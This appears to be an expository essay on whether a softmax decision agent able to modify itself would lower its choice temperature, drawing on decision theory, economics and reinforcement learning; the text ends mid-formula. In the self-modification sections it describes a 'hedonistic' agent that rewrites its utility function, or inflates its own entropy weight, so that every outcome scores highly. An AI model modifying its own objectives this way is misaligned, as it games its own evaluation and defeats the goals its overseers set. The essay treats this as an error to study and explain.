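# Whether a self-modifying softmax agent would choose to lower its own temperature

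## Softmax choice, temperature and self-modification

A softmax agent picks better options more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best. One number, the temperature, sets how random its choices are. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly among its options, and as the temperature falls towards zero it picks the best one nearly every time. Physicists call the rule the Boltzmann distribution, and economists call it the logit model. Softmax is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. Large language models usually pick their next word by the same formula.

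An agent that could reset its own temperature might lower it to zero and become a maximizer, an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility. It might also keep its current temperature or choose one in between. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent able to rewrite itself will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions pursue it too. His argument doesn't address randomness. A softmax agent might protect its randomness along with its goals, or remove it for the sake of those goals, and which makes sense depends on what the randomness is.

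### The softmax rule

Write uᵢ for the utility of option i, the number that stands for how good the option is to the agent, and T for the temperature. The softmax rule gives option i the probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. Many authors write β for 1/T, the inverse temperature, so that a high β means a sharp chooser.

Take two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The figures below come straight from the formula.

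| Temperature | Chance of the better option | Entropy | KL divergence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

The bottom row is a limit, because setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero. As T approaches zero, the rule approaches argmax, which always picks an option with the highest utility. Because the options are worth 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better option equals the agent's expected utility, which is 0.73 at T = 1.

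At a given temperature T, the odds that a softmax agent picks the better of two options depend only on the gap between their utilities. The odds are exp(gap/T), so a gap of 1 gives about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5. Options worth 101 and 100 would give the same odds as options worth 1 and 0.

Those odds also stay the same when a third option is added, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that if this property is stated as a condition on utility gaps, and better options must get higher probability, then the rule must be exponential once there are three or more options. With only two, any rule under which the better option's chance rises with the gap would meet these conditions, so the two-option example illustrates softmax but doesn't rule out other rules.

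The same property also means that duplicating a worse option makes the agent less likely to choose the better one. If the option worth 0 is replaced with ten copies of itself, the agent's chance of taking the better option at T = 1 drops from 73% to 21%, because each copy gets its own share of probability. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Together, the paraphrases get about 91% of the probability. An argmax agent would still take the better option every time, even with ten copies of the worse one. So how much value an agent loses at a given temperature depends on how the options are divided up.

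### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities pᵢ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with natural logarithms. An even split between two options has the highest entropy that two options allow, ln 2 or about 0.69. A sure thing has none. The third column of the table shows the agent's entropy falling as its temperature does, slowly at first: going from T = 2 to T = 1 takes away less than a tenth of a unit, while going from 0.5 to 0 removes more than a third of one.

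KL divergence (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The last column uses the even split as the default, q. With this default, the divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy, so the last two columns add up to 0.69, apart from rounding. An agent that dislikes departing from this default therefore behaves exactly like one that likes entropy.

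Any other default breaks the tie between the two measures. Suppose the agent's default is to take the better option 88% of the time. Then the choices it makes at T = 0.5 have a divergence of zero from the default, though their entropy is still 0.37. An even split has more entropy and now lies 0.43 away. (Measured in the opposite direction the distance was 0.33. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it matters which distribution is the default.)

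### Temperature and the scale of utility

The softmax formula divides each utility by T, so doubling every utility changes the choice probabilities exactly as halving T would. An agent choosing between options worth 2 and 0 at T = 1 picks the better one 88% of the time, the same as an agent choosing between options worth 1 and 0 at T = 0.5. We therefore can't tell how random an agent at T = 1 is until we fix the units of utility. Pitis makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a claim about the right temperature is meaningless unless the scale of reward is fixed first.

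Economists who fit the softmax rule to choice data can estimate only the product of the scale and the utilities, so they usually set the scale to 1 and estimate the rest. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that being unable to identify the scale from data does not mean that it does not exist.

The warning matters for an agent that can edit itself. It could halve its temperature, which changes how it chooses, or double its utilities, which changes the numbers it assigns to outcomes. Either edit would produce the same behaviour at the next choice. Fixing the utilities at 1 and 0 gives T a definite meaning and keeps the two edits distinct.

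### What the randomness could be

Different kinds of agents can produce the same 73%. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, an economics paper about people who give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, sorts the explanations into three classes: preferences that change at random, failures to choose the best option, and deliberate randomization. Theories of limited reasoning add a fourth, a cost of information.

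If the randomness is error, the agent wants the better option every time and sometimes slips.

If the randomness in the agent's choices comes from shifting taste, its utilities vary from moment to moment and it takes whichever option is best at the time. If these variations are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the softmax rule exactly.

If the agent values randomness, it maximizes expected utility plus an entropy bonus, a weight times the entropy of its own choices.

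If the randomness reflects a penalty on using information, the agent loses utility in proportion to the KL divergence of its choices from a default distribution. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses this model, with the inverse temperature as the exchange rate between information and utility.

An agent can want to randomize without being a softmax agent. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who mix their choices because they prefer the resulting lottery to any single option. In that model, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, whereas under softmax with fixed utilities it always makes every existing option less likely. The entropy bonus is a narrower idea, which Pitis interprets as the value to an agent of being able to choose rather than having the outcome imposed on it.

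### A model of self-modification

Systems that set their own temperature already exist. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a small network that reads a language model's internal state before each token (a word or piece of a word). With a learned probability, the network changes the temperature, drawing a new value between a fixed minimum and maximum. The researchers trained the network and the language model on the same reward, for correct answers to mathematics problems. A model with four billion parameters trained this way averaged 40.9% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 38.5% after training at a fixed temperature of 1 and 39.7% with the best competing method. The learned temperatures were high in uncertain stretches of reasoning and low for arithmetic and final answers.

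That softmax system can adjust its own temperature, but training gave it that control. The set-up does not require the system to consider what a future version of itself would do and whether it would approve. Studying that requires a model of an agent choosing its successor.

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter published a formal model of self-modification in 2016. At each time step, the agent's action has two parts. The first affects the world, and the second selects the policy that will choose the next action. A policy is a complete rule mapping past experience to actions. The agent can keep its current policy or select a different one. The environment responds only to the first part, and utility depends only on what happens in the world, so self-modification affects utility only through what the next policy does.

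The available names can be "softmax at T = 2", "softmax at T = 1" and so on down to argmax, so that the second half of each action sets the temperature. This requires one change to the 2016 model, in which a policy picks a single action for each history, because a softmax policy gives a probability to every action. The model extends easily to softmax policies, but its theorems do not automatically apply to them.

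What the agent names depends on how it values a future in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways.

A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have at the time, so it does best by installing one that assigns maximum utility to everything. In the two-option case, it would raise the worse option's utility from 0 to 1 and from then on score 1 whichever option it picked, at any temperature. It would then pick each option half the time, so its expected utility at T = 1, measured by its old utilities, would fall from 0.73 to 0.5.

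An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep making the choices, so choosing a new policy doesn't change the utility it expects. At T = 1, it expects to take the better option 73% of the time whether it switches to T = 0 or T = 100. It is therefore indifferent between them and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the policy it selects will determine its later actions. It predicts what a successor at T = 0.5 would choose and evaluates those choices by its current utilities.

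The ignorant and realistic agents judge a modified future self by their current utility function. The hedonistic agent does not, and so it loses its goals. The ignorant agent is still unsafe because it does not foresee what its edits do. An agent's goals survive when it both uses its current utility function and foresees the effects of its edits. To see why, suppose a realistic agent already chooses optimally and considers a successor that would act worse, by the agent's current utility function, in some situation that could really arise. Choosing that successor is worth strictly less than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent will not do it. The next policy is therefore as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that. The guarantee covers only the path that the agent actually follows, so a successor may act very badly in situations that never come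 up.

Hibbard (2011) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions, assuming that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that assumption and showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes. Their result guarantees performance as measured by the original utility function, but it doesn't preserve the agent's way of choosing, so the policy can still change if the new one does equally well.

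The softmax agent, however, fails the theorem's first condition because it does not always choose optimally, including when it chooses a successor. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this condition matters. They considered agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to some small amount ε in expected discounted utility. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, a loss at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1) when valued today. An agent can therefore install a successor that will lose ε/γ^(t−1) at step t and still be within ε of the best choice now. This possible loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

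This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. Their agents are also related to the softmax agent but differ from it, since its mistakes follow a definite distribution in which bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones. Tětek and colleagues list random models of limited rationality, including the information-cost model, as future work.

### Changing the rule and changing what makes it best

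"Would the agent lower its temperature?" can mean either whether it would do so under its current limitations or whether it would remove the limitations that may make its current temperature the best choice. Similarly, someone with a bad knee could sensibly refuse to walk faster on it, since walking slowly may be best given the knee, but still choose to have it repaired.

With an entropy bonus, lowering the temperature can mean changing either the agent's choice rule, which has temperature T, or its values, which put weight w on entropy. The distribution that maximizes expected utility plus w times entropy is the softmax rule with T = w, a standard result that Pitis also derives from axioms. Suppose both start at 1. The agent could set T to 0.5 and leave w alone, or it could set w to 0.5 and let T follow. Either way, it takes the better option 88% of the time at the next choice. But after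 the first change it still values randomness as much as before, while the second changes the values that made the old rule best.

For an agent with an information cost, the penalty for departing from the default plays the role of w. The agent could choose more sharply under the current penalty or look for a way to reduce it. If the randomness comes from shifting tastes, the agent already takes the best option by its utilities at that moment, and T measures how widely those utilities vary, so the agent could lower T only by making its tastes vary less. If the randomness is plain error, the agent could change only its choice rule, because no weight or penalty makes the errors worthwhile.

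These edits change different parts of the 2016 model. Changing T alone changes the policy, while changing w changes the utility function, which is the kind of edit the present standard was meant to judge. Changing the price of information may do neither, if that price is a fact about the agent's hardware that the agent could alter much as it alters anything else in the world.

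## The case for lowering it to zero: randomness as error

An agent whose randomness is error should set its temperature to zero, because it has no reason to keep missing the better option. This is nearly trivial for a single decision, since no way of choosing has a higher expected utility than always taking the best option. It is less obvious that lowering the temperature without reaching zero helps, particularly over a series of decisions. Some agents that make mistakes also have no temperature to set.

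### An agent that expects its own mistakes

Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, models an agent that knows it makes mistakes. The agent first chooses a menu, then an item from that menu, and both choices are random. The items are lotteries (gambles with known odds).

Ke's six axioms are conditions on how often the agent picks each option. Every option has some chance of being picked. If the agent picks one lottery more often than another against one set of rivals, it does so against every other set, so its choice frequencies reveal a stable preference even though no single choice does. That preference obeys the independence axiom of expected utility theory: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which one the agent prefers. Two technical axioms require that choice probabilities change smoothly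 with the odds in a lottery, and that some lotteries are good or bad enough to push those probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 or 0.

The sixth axiom, which Ke calls rational expectation of mistakes, matters most for self-modification. An agent choosing from a menu has some probability of ending up with each outcome, given its actual chances of picking each item. Under this axiom, the agent is indifferent between the menu and a single lottery with the same probabilities, because it cares about what it will get and not whether its own choices or chance produced it.

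Ke proves that an agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when two formulas describe it. The menu value, which is what the agent thinks a menu is worth, is

V = Σ pᵢuᵢ

where pᵢ is the real chance that it will pick item i. That chance is

pᵢ = φ(uᵢ) / Σⱼ φ(uⱼ)

where φ, the propensity function, is positive and increases with utility. Softmax is the case φ(u) = exp(u/T).

At T = 1, a menu with one item worth 1 and one worth 0 is therefore worth 0.73 to the agent. It would choose a sure 0.8 over this menu 52% of the time, and would give up as much as 0.27 in value to remove the worse item. An agent with shifting tastes would want to keep that item because it is sometimes the better one. If the shifts average out to zero, the same menu is worth 1.31 to that agent, more than the better item alone. The two agents behave identically when they pick an item, and Ke distinguishes them by how they choose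 between menus.

Ke measures error-proneness by φ/φ′, the propensity function divided by its slope. If two agents have the same utilities, the one with the higher φ/φ′ at every level of utility picks the worse of two options more often. For softmax, φ/φ′ equals T at every level, so the temperature is the agent's error-proneness. Other agents can be more error-prone at some levels than at others. Ke's example is someone who chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 90% of cases, but chooses 101 over 100 in only 60%. Real people may be more like that. Ke gave economics students two pairs of gambles on which their answers should split the same way if error-proneness is constant, and the splits differed.

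Ke's agent cannot change φ. It is like an investor who knows roughly how often they invest badly, and how much it costs them, but goes on doing it. Self-modification goes a step beyond Ke's paper by letting the agent pick a new φ for the next stage. Each temperature then works like a menu with the same items but different odds, and the agent values it by what its successor would really choose. (An agent that does not foresee its errors, or makes one while choosing the successor, is a different case.)

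Ke's definitions imply a general result that Ke does not state. If an edit lowers error-proneness at every level of utility, the ratio of the new φ to the old one rises with utility, so the edit shifts probability from worse items to better ones. This makes every menu more valuable, unless its items are all equally good.

### What each step gains

For softmax, a short calculation gives the size of the gain. Let V again be expected utility. When the inverse temperature β rises, each option's probability changes at the rate

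dpᵢ/dβ = pᵢ(uᵢ − V)

so options better than the agent's current average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by uᵢ and adding up gives

dV/dβ = Σ pᵢuᵢ(uᵢ − V) = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − V²

The right-hand side is the variance of utility under the agent's own choices. It is never negative and is zero only if the options are all equally good or the agent no longer chooses at random among unequal ones. Friedrich (2025) proves the same identity for a softmax agent with any default distribution in *The geometry of moral decision making*, and concludes that expected utility strictly increases with β.

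Here are the numbers for one option worth 1 and one worth 0.

| Temperature | β | Expected utility | Variance | Loss against argmax | T ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering T from 2 to 1 gains 0.11, lowering it to 0.5 gains another 0.15, and lowering it from there to zero gains 0.12. Most of that last gain comes by T = 0.1, where the agent misses only about once in 22,000 choices. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, find the same pattern in sequential problems. For policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, they show that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/T, whereas earlier estimates had it shrinking only in proportion to T.

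The last column of the table is an upper limit on the loss. At temperature T, the softmax distribution maximizes expected utility plus T times entropy. Argmax has no entropy, so its total is just the utility of the best option, u_max. The softmax total must be at least as high:

V + TH ≥ u_max

The loss, u_max − V, is therefore at most TH. The entropy H over n options is at most ln n, so the loss is at most T ln n. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) contains a different proof of the same bound.

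With two options the bound is loose, and at T = 2 it is useless because it exceeds 1, the most the agent can lose. The bound is more informative when there are many options. At T = 0.1, with one option worth 1 and a million worth 0, the agent picks the good one only about 2% of the time. So a temperature that is safe with a few options may be far too high with many. At zero the number of options no longer matters, which gives an error-prone agent a reason to lower its temperature all the way to zero rather than just to a low value.

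Such an agent could also reduce its losses by making its bad options worse. Ke points out that at T = 1, a menu with items worth 2.1 and 1 has a value of about 1.83, while a menu with an item worth 2 and something terrible has a value of nearly 2. Both items in the first menu are better than their counterparts in the second, but the terrible item is easier to avoid. In the two-option example, lowering the worse option from 0 to −3 raises the menu value from 0.73 to 0.93. This wouldn't help an argmax agent, because improving every item on a menu never hurts it.

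### Sequences of decisions

In a sequence, each choice affects which options come up later, so the calculation for one decision doesn't settle the matter. Pitis proves a version for sequences in Proposition 4.3 of the 2026 paper, which covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which later rewards count for less. It states that actual return, meaning the expected discounted sum of rewards with no entropy bonus, never falls as β rises.

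The proof compares two policies, one at temperature T₁ and one at a higher temperature T₂. Their returns are J₁ and J₂, and their total discounted entropies are H₁ and H₂. Each policy maximizes return plus its own temperature times entropy.

At T₁, the cool policy does at least as well as the hot one:

J₁ + T₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + T₁H₂, so J₁ − J₂ ≥ T₁(H₂ − H₁)

At T₂, the hot policy does at least as well as the cool one:

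J₂ + T₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + T₂H₁, so J₁ − J₂ ≤ T₂(H₂ − H₁)

Together, these inequalities give T₁(H₂ − H₁) ≤ T₂(H₂ − H₁). Since T₂ is the larger temperature, H₂ − H₁ can't be negative. By the first inequality, J₁ − J₂ is then at least zero, so the cool policy earns at least as much as the hot one.

Pitis describes the result as standard, but it is about an agent that plans for return plus entropy, as Pitis's axioms require. An agent whose randomness is error does not plan that way. Ke's agent values a later menu at the plain average of what it will actually get, so the proposition can fail for that agent.

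Suppose the agent first chooses between a guaranteed 1 and a second menu, which holds one item worth 1 and a thousand items worth 0. Applying Ke's formulas at both stages with the same temperature gives these figures.

| Temperature | Value of the second menu | Chance of entering it | Expected utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1% | 0.989 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 12% | 0.970 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 39% | 0.983 |
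| 0 | 1 | any (a tie) | 1 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.125 makes the agent worse off. At 0.2, it expects to do terribly in the second menu, so it almost never enters. At 0.125, it expects to do fairly well there, so it enters much more often, but once there it still picks a worthless item a quarter of the time. As in Ke's observation about terrible options, improving the second menu makes the agent less likely to avoid it.

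Expected utility is still highest at a temperature of zero, but lowering the temperature does not always increase it. In this example, expected utility has a local peak near T = 0.18. An agent that could change its temperature only in small steps would stop there, while one that could jump would go straight to zero.

As Pitis proves, an agent that plans for return plus entropy never does worse as its temperature falls, but here its return starts much lower. At T = 0.2 it earns only 0.23, because the second menu offers a thousand extra ways to be random and the agent enters it almost nine times out of ten.

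There is still a limit on how much Ke's agent can lose on the way. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, study programs that, like Ke's agent, value later states by the softmax average. The gap between such a program's values and the best possible ones ends up no larger than T ln n/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is a hundred times the limit for a single decision, but it falls to zero as the temperature does. Pan and colleagues also tested such a program on a small grid where it had to find an apple, and higher fixed values of β gave smaller errors.

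If the sequence never ends, the value of a temperature may not be well defined, because the value of the agent's future depends on how it will choose, and how it will choose depends on the value it assigns to that future. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives an example with two states, one of them final, in which two different valuations are each self-consistent at β = 16.55, a temperature of about 0.06. A learning program in the paper's experiment kept switching between the two. Ke's extension to many stages avoids the problem because it has a last stage, from which the agent can reason backwards. Argmax with discounting also avoids it, because only one valuation is consistent.

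### Slips and bad estimates

The case for lowering the temperature to zero assumes that the agent knows exactly what its options are worth and makes mistakes only because it sometimes picks a worse option at random. An agent whose estimates are wrong can make mistakes even if it always picks the option it rates highest.

Economists usually model mistakes in the second way. In the standard model, as Ke describes it, each option has a true utility uᵢ, but the agent sees only a noisy signal uᵢ + εᵢ and picks the option with the highest signal. If the noise is independent and Gumbel with scale T, the agent's choices follow softmax at temperature T, just as they do with shifting tastes. Ke also shows that softmax is the only rule of the form φ(uᵢ)/Σφ(uⱼ) that independent, identically distributed noise can produce. So we can't tell which kind of error a softmax agent is making from how often it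 picks each option.

The second kind of agent already uses argmax. It always takes the option it estimates to be best, but its estimates vary randomly. Its choice rule has no temperature to lower, so it can improve its choices only by estimating better. Suppose its noise has a scale of 1, so that it picks the better of our two options 73% of the time. Averaging four independent estimates of each option would halve the noise and raise that figure to about 87%. More estimates would help further, but no finite number would raise it to 100%, and each one may take time or effort.

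Many agents will have both noisy estimates and a nonzero temperature. An agent with the same noise in its estimates that then applies softmax at T = 1 picks the better option 66% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero raises that to 73%, and raising it further requires better estimates. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* models human learners this way, with one parameter for imprecise learning and another for choice temperature, and uses simulations to estimate how much each reduces reward. In one of the three conditions tested, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the others, so the two kinds of noise can move in opposite directions.

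The difference also matters for the safety of self-modification. Tětek and colleagues found that worst-case losses grow exponentially for agents that choose imperfectly, but not for agents that choose perfectly from slightly wrong knowledge. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, its loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself, because it never picks a successor that looks worse to it and its view of what is worse is nearly right. However, their agents have fixed errors, while the noisy estimator draws new ones at each choice, so the result doesn't carry over automatically.

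In people, much of the noise seems to come before the choice. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that try to locate it. In one, people combined several uncertain cues to work out which answer was right, and saw the same trials more than once. The analysis attributed two thirds of the noise in their behaviour to randomness in the inference itself. Choices between gambles suggest the same. People reverse themselves about a quarter of the time when two gambles have similar expected values, but in two studies they were inconsistent only 2% and 5% of the time when one gamble was plainly better in every respect. Sanborn and colleagues argue that noise added after the calculation can't easily explain this difference.

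The case for zero therefore applies only to randomness that enters after an agent has formed its estimates. An agent that computes the right utilities and then samples its action from a softmax distribution should switch to argmax. But an agent would gain little from the switch if most of its noise is in its estimates, as seems to be true of people.

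## The case for keeping it: randomness as part of what the agent wants

An agent gains from a lower temperature only if its present choices are worse, by its own standard, than the ones it would make after the change. That may not be true if its tastes shift from moment to moment, as in economists' random utility models, or if it values randomness in its own choices, as in their perturbed utility models. Either kind of agent can have a reason to keep its temperature.

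### Tastes that shift

In a random utility model, option i is worth uᵢ + εᵢ to the agent, where uᵢ is its average value and εᵢ is a shock that changes with every choice. The agent sees the shocks before it chooses and takes the option with the highest total.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this model in 1927, with shocks that follow a normal distribution. Duncan Luce derived softmax separately in 1959 from the condition that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Holman and Marley later found that Thurstone's model gives softmax exactly if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*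 (McFadden, 1972) brought the model into the statistical study of economic choices.

A Gumbel shock with scale T and an average of zero satisfies

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/T − 0.577))

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded. The best total on a menu is below x only if every total is, so we multiply these probabilities across the options. The inner exponentials add up, and the result is

P(best ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − M)/T − 0.577)), with M = T ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

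The best total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, with the same scale and a mean of M. M, the expected maximum, is what the agent gets on average by always taking the option it likes best. With options worth 1 and 0 on average and T = 1, M is ln(e + 1), or about 1.31.

The choice probabilities follow from the same property. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture slides, sets one option against the best of its rivals. Since the best rival is itself a Gumbel variable, a choice among many options reduces to a choice between two. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of scale T has a logistic distribution, so option i wins with probability

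1 / (1 + exp((R − uᵢ)/T))

where R is the expected maximum of the rivals. Substituting the formula for R gives the softmax rule at temperature T.

Other shocks can also produce softmax choice probabilities if the agent only ever compares two options. Yellott proves that if it also chooses among three, Gumbel shocks are the only independent shocks with a common distribution that do so. Gumbel shocks also follow from a weaker premise than Luce's. If someone may take one drink from a tray with a coffee, a tea and a milk, it seems reasonable that their chance of taking coffee should be the same if the tray held ten identical cups of each. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel shocks guarantee this for every number of copies.

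Suppose the agent stops choosing what it likes best at the moment and always takes the option that is better on average. The shocks to that option average zero, so the agent's average utility falls by 0.31, from 1.31 to 1. An agent whose randomness is error gains 0.27 from the same change in behaviour. The difference between the two results is 0.58, which is the agent's entropy at T = 1. The formulas imply that, for any menu, M exceeds the plain average Σ pᵢuᵢ by exactly T times entropy. So the more random the behaviour, the more it matters whether the randomness is error or part of what the agent wants.

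This agent loses nothing when it makes choices that look like mistakes. With Gumbel shocks, the size of the best total is independent of which option has it. The agent takes the option worth 0 on average in 27% of cases, and its average total in those cases is 1.31, the same as in the other 73%.

### Whether it would steady its tastes

This agent could lower T only by making its tastes less variable. That looks like a bad idea if it values each future choice by the tastes it will have at the time. The expected maximum is 1.95 at T = 2, 1.31 at T = 1, 1.06 at T = 0.5 and 1 at T = 0. Its slope with respect to T is the entropy of the agent's choices, which is never negative. Larger shocks help because the agent chooses after it sees them, so it can benefit from the high ones and usually avoid the low ones. By this measure, it should make its tastes as variable as it can.

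Whether that calculation is right depends on what a shock is. Someone may like tea on cold days and water after a run. Their utility function can cover both the drink and the conditions, so it stays the same when the weather or their thirst changes. If shocks are changes of this kind, then by the present standard (judging a modified future self by the utility function the agent has now), the menu is worth 1.31, and the agent has no reason to reduce the randomness.

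The answer changes if the shocks alter the utility function itself and nothing in the world or the agent's body accounts for them. Under the present standard, the agent then values future choices by its present utilities. If those utilities are the averages, 1 and 0, a successor with shifting tastes is worth 0.73 and one with steady tastes is worth 1. The agent would steady its tastes for the same gain of 0.27 that an error-prone agent gets from argmax. If its present utilities include today's shocks, it would want to make today's favourite permanent, even on the 27% of days when that favourite is the option worth less on average. I think most people would find that edit perverse, which suggests that they see their own changing tastes as more like thirst than like a new set of values.

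### An agent that values the spread

In the other model, the agent's tastes stay put and it chooses a whole probability distribution over its options. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe an agent that maximizes

Σ pᵢuᵢ − Σ c(pᵢ)

where c is a convex function, one that curves upwards and so can reward the agent for spreading its choices. Different functions give different rules. With a quadratic c, the agent may never touch its worst options. With c(p) = τ p ln p, the second sum becomes an entropy bonus with weight τ (the weight written w earlier), and the agent follows the softmax rule.

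How much would such an agent lose by choosing in some other way? Let s be the softmax distribution at temperature τ, so that sᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all the options. Taking logarithms gives uᵢ = τ ln sᵢ + τ ln Z. Put this into the agent's score for any distribution p:

Σ pᵢuᵢ + τH(p) = τ ln Z + τ Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ − τ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = τ ln Z − τD(p‖s)

The KL divergence D(p‖s) is zero if p equals s and positive otherwise. Softmax at temperature τ is therefore the agent's single best distribution, and any other scores lower by exactly τ times the divergence. The best score, τ ln Z, is also the expected maximum utility of a random utility agent with T = τ. The two agents put the same value on every menu, but the random utility agent does so because it expects good shocks, while this agent likes spreading probability across the options.

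The table gives the scores for options worth 1 and 0. The second and third columns use a weight of τ = 1 for every temperature.

| Temperature | Score with τ = 1 | Loss against T = 1 | Score if τ changes along with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.285 | 0.028 | 1.948 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 1.246 | 0.067 | 1.063 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 1 |

An agent with τ = 1 keeps T = 1. It would rather toss a fair coin, for a score of 1.193, than always take the better option. It prefers randomness this strongly only because the gap between the options is small compared with τ. If the better option were worth 5, always taking it would lower the agent's score by less than 0.01 compared with keeping T = 1.

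An agent that values entropy would still have reason to change a temperature that differs from τ. For example, an agent with τ = 0.5 running at T = 1 scores 1.022. It would cool to 0.5, where it scores 1.063, and stop there, because cooling to zero would lower its score to 1. The identity holds for every menu, so T = τ is always the right setting.

### Scoring a successor by its own weight

So far the agent has changed only its temperature, but it could also change τ, the weight it gives entropy. The last column of the table shows an incorrect way to evaluate that change, which is to score each successor's choices using the successor's own weight. The slope of that score is again the entropy, so the score always rises with temperature. A successor with a weight of 100 would score 69.8 while picking the better option barely more than half the time. Its choices yield less utility than the present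 agent's and add less than 0.12 of entropy. Almost all of the rise in score comes from multiplying the entropy by 100.

An agent that raises its own entropy weight to score higher makes the same mistake as the hedonistic agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). The paper caps utility at 1 for each step, so its hedonistic agent reaches a maximum, but an entropy weight has no upper limit.

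By the agent's current standard, a successor with a weight of 2 counts only as an agent that chooses at T = 2. It scores 1.285, which is 0.028 less than the score with no change. A successor with a weight of zero scores 1. So the agent keeps its weight for the same reason it keeps its temperature.

Everitt and colleagues' proof that realistic agents make only harmless changes to themselves does not quite establish that an agent that values randomness would keep its temperature. In their model, utility depends on what happens, but entropy also depends on the probabilities of actions the agent could have taken and didn't. The KL identity proves the claim for a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, only one policy maximizes discounted reward plus discounted entropy at a fixed entropy weight, and it is again a softmax policy. A successor that behaved differently in any situation that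 could arise would therefore lower the total.

### Chance, choice and the option premium

An agent that values entropy for its own sake will want to keep it, just as an agent that makes errors will want to stop making them. It is harder to explain why an agent should value entropy at all. Pitis tries to derive the entropy bonus from principles about how an agent ought to choose.

Valuing randomness conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes and therefore never more than the best of them. The entropy-valuing agent, however, assigns a value of 1.31 to a 73/27 mixture of options worth 1 and 0. Pitis responds by distinguishing chance from choice. The axiom governs chance, which is randomness imposed by the environment. When the agent itself selects, it could still do something else, for example because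 it has just learned something, while an agent bound to a lottery with the same odds could not. The option premium is the extra value of being the one who selects.

Four axioms turn this idea into a theorem:

1. Expected utility. The agent's preferences over lotteries between fixed plans obey the usual axioms, including independence. A fixed plan contains no randomizing by the agent, only by the environment.
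2. Dynamic consistency. The agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action by what follows that action.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds between two options depend only on the gap in their utilities. In addition, the chance that the agent picks an option depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
4. Monotonicity. A better option gets a higher probability, and improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

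Pitis also assumes at least three actions, discounting, and an agent that averages over the environment's randomness in the ordinary way when a new menu lies on the other side of it. Under these assumptions, an agent satisfies the third and fourth axioms exactly when there is some positive β for which three things hold. It chooses by softmax. Its choices maximize expected utility plus 1/β times entropy. And it values each menu at

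V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQᵢ)

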